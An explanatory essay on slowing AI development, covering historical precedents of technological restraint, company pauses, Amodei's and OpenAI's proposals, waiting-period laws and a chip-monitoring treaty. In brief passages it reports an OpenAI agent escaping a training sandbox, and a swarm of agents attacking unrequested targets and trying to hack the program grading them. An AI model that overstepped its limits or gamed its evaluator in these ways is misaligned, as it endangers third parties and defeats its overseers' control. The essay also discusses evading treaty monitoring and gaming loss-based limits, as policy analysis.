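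Editing the genes of embryos is somewhat more tempting, because it could spare a child a serious disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited twins. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that China then changed its law and that He served three years in prison. Such editing is now illegal in the United States, across Europe and in much of the world, according to *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* (Flinn, 2025). Japan joined them with a law in July 2026, according to *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

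The pressure on these bans is growing. In May 2025, three organizations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They repeated the call in November because of commercial efforts to normalize the practice, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Knoepfler's *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026) asked for a temporary moratorium in June 2026, after a laboratory at Columbia University reported more precise edits to human embryos. Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, wants to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to Stein's *Making gene-edited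 babies is illegal* (2026). If a safe method appears, these bans will face more pressure in the next ten years than they did in the last ten.

### How many countries built the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

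*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), a survey of technologies that people abandoned or left unbuilt, estimates that roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes were undertaken or considered. Ten countries built nuclear weapons, so between two thirds and three quarters of these programmes did not produce one, though some never got beyond studying the idea.

Several pressures have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, specialized plants, so exporters can hinder a weapons programme by refusing to sell the equipment. The United States also protected its allies and pressed some of them, including South Korea and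 Taiwan in the 1970s, to give up their programmes. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, still acquired nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear weapons are the proper test of whether humanity can control technology, because nothing else can do what they do. Many countries built them and still keep stockpiles, despite international efforts at control. Grace cites the same history as an impressive example of coordination. The two sides judge that history by different measures. No great power gave up the bomb, as the determinists' theory predicts, but most of the countries that could probably have built one did not, and far fewer did than Kennedy forecast.

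A defender of Mechanize's test can say that Japan and West Germany abstained because they had a substitute in American protection. But if an ally's weapon counts as a substitute, an ally's AI might too. Most countries could then do without their own superintelligence programme, and an agreement would need to bind mainly the few that refuse to depend on anyone else, which are also the hardest to persuade.

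### The ozone treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries only to halve their CFC use. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. The treaty restricted CFC trade with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to do so, and rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones stop using CFCs. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it.

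CFCs fit Mechanize's test well, since manufacturers found other gases that did the same work. But whether a technology has a substitute can depend on whether anyone has funded the search for one, and the substitutes for CFCs were partly a result of the restrictions. DuPont, the largest producer, let its research on alternatives lapse in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again.

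In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, which meant someone was breaking the ban. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere, scientists could detect the breach without entering any factories.

### Counting what people left unbuilt

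Grace lists other technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, recreational drugs and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Her most striking example is the US drug regulator's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but wonders whether the last two are simply not very useful.

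The list is good evidence that slowing a technology is not radical or unheard of, but it is weaker evidence about a race between great powers. A country that went without a strep vaccine did not expect a rival that had one to overpower it, and people who wanted to stop fracking could buy oil and gas from elsewhere.

Maas collected cases in which rivalry was more intense. American, British and Soviet planners all gave up "death dust", radioactive material for spreading over enemy territory. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, cancelled a ten-year AI programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions. Maas later put the full collection at about 160 candidate cases, many of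 which still need proper analysis.

He argues that even a long list probably misses most of the cases. Historians remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while an abandoned project may survive only in a footnote or an unopened file. Suppose people seriously considered a hundred technologies, built sixty and abandoned forty. If all of the sixty left records but only ten of the forty did, a historian would find seventy technologies and conclude that people abandon one in seven, when the true figure is two in five.

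A list compiled by looking for restraint can make restraint seem more common than it was. It leaves out the technologies that people considered in the same period and went on to build, so it can't show how often people held back. Some of the explanations are also doubtful. Maas writes that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time may be explanation enough. If engineers dropped a project because it cost too much or did not work, that is little evidence that they would have dropped an affordable one that worked.

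Maas concedes that motives are hard to separate. He finds only a few cases in which people seem to have held back because of the risks, a treaty, their country's reputation or public pressure. Many of the others resulted from political infighting and cost. Even so, he thinks the record of restraint is better than one would expect if states simply pursued their interests, and better than people at the time often expected.

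### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases with frontier AI. Several entries are rough judgements, above all those on military value.

| Case | Military value | Substitutes | Who could do it | Visibility of the work | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machinery | Indirect | Few | Britain at first, then anyone with its artisans | Low | About 70 years for cotton machinery, with many leaks |
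| US encryption exports | High for intelligence services | Foreign products | Any competent programmer | Very low | About two decades, until 1999 |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons | Many states | Low | In the US since 1969; Soviet breach from 1975 to at least 1992 |
| Recombinant DNA | Not the concern in 1974 | Other experiments | Specialist laboratories | Fairly high, through publication and grants | Seven months, then rules |
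| Human cloning | None soon | Other ways to have children | Specialist laboratories | Low until a birth | Since 1997 |
| Gene-edited children | None soon | Embryo testing, for most couples | A growing number of laboratories | Low until a birth | One publicly known breach, in 2018 |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | An ally's protection | Dozens of states | High, because of large plants and tests | Since 1970, with several exceptions |
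| CFCs | Very little | Other gases | Chemical companies | High, in the atmosphere | Since 1987, with a breach in the 2010s |
| Frontier AI | High | Partial | A few companies, mostly in the US and China | High for data centres, low for methods | No binding limit yet |

Military value alone does not predict the outcome. Nuclear weapons have the most military value of any case in the table, yet restraint on their spread has worked better than the British ban on machinery. Visibility seems to matter a lot. The controls that failed worst covered things a person could carry in a suitcase, in his head or on a disk, while the best-kept international limits cover uranium plants and a gas that anyone can measure. With so few cases, though, other patterns are possible, and the availability of substitutes fits the table almost as well.

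### Which cases resemble advanced AI

Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison in terms of how much a country could gain. A country that believes superintelligence would give its owner decisive power has as strong a motive to build it as any country had to build the bomb. Large training runs, like uranium enrichment, also need expensive facilities and specialized equipment from a few suppliers.

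AI differs from the bomb in how it is funded. A government has to pay for a whole bomb programme before it gets any benefit, while AI companies sell each improved model and use the income to build the next. Maas lists four conditions that helped people abandon technologies in the past: no profitable intermediate steps, a long and uncertain path to the goal, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He judged in 2022 that all four were missing or weaker for AI. The first two have weakened further since, now that several rival companies earn billions from the intermediate steps.

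A finished AI model resembles encryption software in that it is a file, and once a company has released it, no government can get every copy back. The attempts to control encryption in the 1990s therefore suggest that models already public would be hard to control. Those attempts are a poor guide to whether governments could stop companies from training larger models, because that training requires a data centre and writing an encryption program did not.

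Britain's ban on exporting machinery is the closest precedent for controls on AI chips, which also try to keep industrial equipment from rivals. According to the blog post on the British ban, the two cases differ in two ways. A spinning jenny was simple enough to copy, whereas the equipment for making chips has thousands of parts, many of them advanced products from third countries. The British customs service was also weak, while many foreign firms today obey American restrictions because they fear the penalties. Both differences favour the modern controls. But British policy was slow to adapt as the most important knowledge moved from individual artisans to small teams and then to machine tools. Controls on chips could fall behind in the same way if algorithmic progress makes chips less important.

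The Soviet biological weapons programme is the precedent that should most worry supporters of an AI treaty. The Soviet government publicly signed the convention banning such weapons, broke it at dozens of sites and denied doing so for years. Violations were hard to detect, however, because the convention had no inspectors and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. A large data centre is easier to find, though it may be just as hard to tell from outside what its computers are doing.

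Cloning and recombinant DNA resemble AI mainly in that scientists and the public took a danger seriously before anyone had been hurt. Neither offered a quick advantage to whoever abandoned restraint, so Barnett and colleagues are right to discount them as evidence about a race. The two cases would become relevant again if most decision-makers came to believe that superintelligence would harm its own builders. Grace argues that an AI likely to destroy the world when someone switches it on is like the countless useless machines that nobody bothers to make. Teller's giant bomb may be an example from the nuclear arms race. It would have been more powerful than any other weapon, but it is hard to think of a war in which using it would have helped.

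The world could tolerate fewer breaches with superintelligence than with any of these technologies. Slater's mill did not end Britain's industrial lead, and one illegal experiment in China did not make edited children common. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, fewer than Kennedy feared. If an uncontrolled superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, a single completed project could be too many. But secret projects do not always get far. The Soviet Union worked on genetic engineering for war for almost two decades, yet by 1990 its biological weapons stockpile still contained no genetically modified strains.

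## Slowing by companies and national law

A company can slow its own AI development without anyone's permission, and a government can slow every company on its territory without a treaty. Neither requires the United States and China to trust each other, which is partly why almost all attempts to slow AI since 2023 have been at the company or national level.

### Spending a lead

A company that is ahead can pause to work on safety and still finish first, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". The pause doesn't require anyone else's cooperation or give anyone new power over the rest of the industry, but it can last only about as long as the company's lead over the runner-up.

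Planning to slow down later can also backfire, because each company may race harder now to build the lead it would need. If they all do so, they reach the dangerous stage sooner, and none of them has much of a lead.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that a thief could copy and run. No security incident had forced the decision. The company also held back general releases of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improved, and began moving more than 100 people into alignment, security and safeguards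 work.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair for Anthropic, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But it is a small delay to the Singularity, and the actual delay is probably shorter than six weeks, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving the models they already have. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

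OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after one of its AI agents escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. The company's leaders later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They think shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

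### Dropping out of the race

A company can also stop even if it knows it will fall behind its rivals. Carlsmith gives several reasons why it might. The company may think the risk of going on is too high, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will. It may hope to ease the competitive pressure on its rivals, or want to act as it thinks everyone in its position should. It could also assign its staff to safety research and share the results freely.

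The companies that stay in the race are as dangerous as before. Under the assumptions used earlier for teams of inventors, if one of five equal companies leaves, the average wait for the invention rises by a quarter, for example from two years to two and a half. That delay would be longer than Anthropic's six weeks, but the company that left would lose its position at the frontier.

No leading AI developer has dropped out of the race. Anthropic has argued that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wants (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The argument is convenient for a front-runner, but Vinge's premises also imply that one company can do little by abstaining.

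### Three open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed. Felstead writes that no laboratory paused, because none could be confident the others would follow. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

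The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, was more ambitious but narrower. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It did not ask companies to stop ordinary AI work. No government has enacted the ban.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed a third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later if necessary. Carlsmith, who favours the same approach, calls it "building the brakes". Employees have some leverage that the general public lacks, because their companies depend on their work, but that dependence decreases as AI does more of the work.

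Less than two months later, Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title as the employees' letter and linked to their website. The letter may have influenced him, but he gave other reasons for changing his mind.

### How Amodei's position changed

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". He dismissed the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it much, because other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian countries would continue if democracies held back. He wanted only limited rules for now because, he wrote, government action can destroy economic value and coerces people who doubt the risks and might be right. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary, but said this would depend on stronger evidence of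 "imminent, concrete danger".

By September Amodei thought he had such evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire Internet.

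He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Researchers would therefore have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

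His plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards in his reply, but said that pacing does not mean stopping.

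In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a federal law to require some of this. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

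Amodei has therefore changed his mind about slowing AI but not about stopping it. The word "undesirable" seems to conflict with his remark at Davos that he would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too, and with Anthropic's statement, quoted by Felstead, that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. He may mean that a short pause under a reliable agreement is a useful option but a general halt is bad policy. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had a simpler explanation for Anthropic's earlier proposal. He told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead". The six-week delay is weak evidence against this.

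### Agreements between companies

If the leading companies agreed to slow down together, none would fall behind the others, and the delay could last as long as their joint lead over everyone outside the agreement. However, such an agreement might be illegal in the United States.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing a justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors not to develop and release products. Even a court willing to hear a justification might not accept safety as one. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence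 as an attack on the basic policy of the Act.

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar ones. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides on its own whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but they are unlikely to all stop. The risk is higher if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and highest if the companies make a formal agreement with each other. Commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause work, but they are also evidence of the agreement that the law forbids. A company that lost in court could have to pay triple damages.

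Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei likewise wrote in September that some forms of coordination would need government support.

Competition law may also be one reason Pachocki's proposal has each laboratory adopt common limits individually. Formally, this is closer to separate decisions than to a contract, but a court might still suspect an agreement if rivals announced identical limits after discussing them in public.

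### A limit on capability

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up Pachocki's idea on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still consider it imperative to build smarter AI, but they want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

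They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a text that it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. If *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln *p* over the whole text

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely fragments. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI tests its models on its internal code, which it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical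 problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

In his reply, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's losses and offered to collaborate. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A company that reached the limit could therefore stop improving its pretraining and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

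He also points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so the same figure means different things at different companies, and that the measure is easy to manipulate. A company near a limit could stay within it by testing its model on code that is harder to predict, which would worsen the model's score. Both problems might be manageable if outside evaluators gave every model the same secret test. The problem of reinforcement learning would remain, so the limits would also have to cover what finished models can do.

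Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The education technologist Stephen Downes wrote that the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). This seems too harsh if a company would stop until it met the conditions. But each company would measure its own models and judge its own safeguards, so outsiders would have little way of knowing whether it had done so.

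### Approval and waiting periods

A national law can bind companies that would never agree among themselves to slow down. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this kind of restraint, though still fairly pessimistic overall. He compares AI to nuclear power and commercial flight, and thinks the law could reasonably forbid a developer from continuing until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. A cautious company would then lose nothing to domestic rivals, and the problem with competition law would largely disappear.

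Such a law would not bind foreign developers, so it can gain only about as much time as the country's lead over them. The fear of losing that lead also makes legislators less willing to pass the law. Amodei therefore wants to keep limits on chip exports to China while the United States slows down.

Amodei's outline for Congress has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. The most specific proposal, a speed limit, would make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it calls an experiment and may extend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to set mainly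 a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas.

A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before. In a 60-day wait, researchers do as much work as they would in 50 days with the new model, so they lose ten days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose 30 days. The wait therefore has the most effect when AI is speeding up its own development the most. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

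In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) test the proposal with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In this model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model in turn. If the effect follows a straight line through these two results, a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by about six months, and a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not produce the delay of a year or two he hopes for. The figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has yet observed in full, but the reason for the small effect doesn't depend on the model's details.

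A California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), goes further. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it in December 2026, and from April 2027 it would impose a waiting period and cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). Unlike a waiting period alone, the cap would slow work with old models as well as new ones. It would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past twelve months and have trained at least one very large model. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI development. As with any state law, its effect would depend heavily on whether companies could move the work elsewhere.

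A wait or a compute cap is also easier to apply than approval based on what a model can do. METR's researchers found in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). A regulator deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold would face the same difficulty. To enforce a wait, the regulator only needs to know when training ended and what the company did with the model afterward.

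### Who should set the pace

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which an industry or company shapes regulation to suit itself. Large companies can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones. Making every company wait the same length of time would also tend to keep them in their current order, which benefits the leader.

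The scholar Dave Karpf shares this suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei means what he says and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone its public share offering. Karpf wants stronger regulation that the industry does not design. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

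Karpf is particularly doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf asks who would pay an AI company's evaluators, and argues that if they earn a fifth as much as the employees around them, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks they would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Karpf wrote this in September. Amodei's November plan to require evaluators by law answers part of the objection, but it doesn't settle who would choose them, pay them or act on their reports.

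Sacks and Karpf are right to ask who benefits, but a rule that helps Anthropic could still slow AI down. A stronger reason to doubt that the rules would slow AI is that they might be too weak, as Gould and Bostock argue.

### The delay so far

No one has identified a pause caused by the letters of 2023 and 2025. The employees' letter of 2026 may have helped make slowing down respectable, but nobody can say how many days of delay, if any, resulted. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay from November are real changes of plan, and each company says it gave something up for them. Their effect on the date of the Singularity is smaller than the delays themselves, because other developers carried on. The 37-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculated for a 14-day wait is also too high an estimate for Anthropic's policy alone if its rivals put their new models to work immediately.

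A fair estimate of the total delay is between zero and a few weeks. Progress has not stopped. METR found rapid improvement in November, and the day before Amodei announced his company's delay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI that had helped improve itself.

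## How an international halt would work and what it would demand

A delay longer than the leading country's head start requires its rivals to stop too, and each side needs a way to check that the other has stopped. Most proposals for an international halt rely on counting and inspecting chips, because chips are scarce and large numbers of them are hard to hide.

### Why chips give governments a hold

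Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialized chips, which they usually keep close together because the chips constantly exchange results. The usual chip for comparison is Nvidia's H100, which cost roughly $30,000 in 2025.

Very few companies can make such chips. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors they contain. Most come from a production process that probably only two or three factories support. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips also need. China is building its own supply chain, but it also depends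 on a few large companies, such as Huawei and SMIC.

Inspectors at these factories could count new chips as they left. They would still have to find the chips already in use, which is harder when fewer are in one place. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. They aren't sure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

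Computing hardware is growing fast. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on compute in 2026 at about $670 billion, or roughly 2% of US GDP. Worldwide, companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. Construction on that scale is easy to see from outside, but it also gives investors a great deal to lose from a halt.

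### The draft agreement of 2025

Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They wrote their proposal as a complete treaty with fifteen articles. It aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades, so the halt has no fixed end date.

The United States and China would lead as the first members of an Executive Council that could act only when all its members agreed. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. The authors expect most other countries to join, partly because members could buy AI chips and outsiders normally could not. Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the chips and its status is disputed. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement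 with the United States and the international inspectors. The authors suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. The last column shows how long sixteen H100s would take, under fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency.

| Size of the training run | Rule | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to a week |
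| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, the limit on further training is 10²³ operations. These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The proposal would ideally limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training it.

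Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared data centre, open to foreign inspectors. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these groups. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups above the limit might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

A hidden group of 1,000 H100s could reach the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days, and agencies might not find a group that size, which is a reason to set the chip limit as low as sixteen. Passing the legal limit is still far from building a superintelligence. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips more than three years.

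Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing, because companies could continue to run existing models on them. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so connecting the chips with slow cables is one possible safeguard. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off. Tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips might take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would at first have to be there in person.

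The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or greatly reduce the computing power needed to train it, since better methods would let people do the forbidden work with fewer and fewer chips. The ban covers research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, stays legal.

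A country accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council orders an inspection, the country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The council can call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The other members promise in advance not to treat these as aggression. The attacker must publicly state its purpose, must not annex territory, and must stop once the danger is over.

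A country may leave the treaty after twelve months' notice, but first it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment for making more. Even after leaving, it cannot lawfully try to build superintelligence, and if it does, the other members may still attack its data centres.

### How the draft could fail

Scher and colleagues worry most about countries that never join and member governments that run secret projects. They also mention that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new approach to AI that needed few chips would defeat most of the inspections.

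The draft agreement leaves the world's chips in existence, so a government that openly broke it could start training at once. If countries destroyed the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give everyone else far longer to react. The authors chose monitoring because it lets people keep the benefits of present AI, and they admit they may not have struck the best balance.

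They also warn against waiting. They designed their inspections to catch the training of new models, assuming that existing ones cannot do much dangerous research. Once a model can, inspectors also have to monitor how people use it, which is much harder. In August 2025 they saw no obvious sign that AI had reached that point, but their assumption is harder to rely on now that Claude leads some of Anthropic's research.

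The voting rules are another weak point. Short-notice inspections are the treaty's strongest check, but they need the consent of the whole council, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to break the treaty, could each block inspections of their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and each could still monitor the other with satellites and spies.

The authors concede that neither government wants such an agreement yet. They propose working toward it in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and share information.

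### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a proposal that leaves much more AI development legal. *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", tells a story in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of it, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when that benefits it.

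The two governments make their deal in 2029, when an uncontrolled surge in AI capabilities is in sight. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the old ones through sales records. Then they move nearly all of them into declared data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare.

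The plan assumes that a government would hide the other 1.5% of the chips and put them to the worst possible use. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, such a programme would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. A training run that took one of those laboratories three months would then take seven and a half years. The project calculates that a hidden programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason Plan A doesn't last longer. These figures are sensitive to the share of chips found. If the searchers found 97% instead of 98.5%, the hidden share would double.

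AI development continues after 2029. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. Development pauses in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. For the next five years, these systems work on alignment in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

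A breach would be most dangerous during the pause. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that companies would by then own enormous amounts of compute and know about many powerful methods that regulators had banned. Anyone who broke the deal could use those methods almost immediately, so progress after a collapse might be much faster than if nobody had ever paused. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous the race would be without a pause. If it were 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster race would hardly make matters worse. But if the risk were 10% and a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, the pause could make things much worse.

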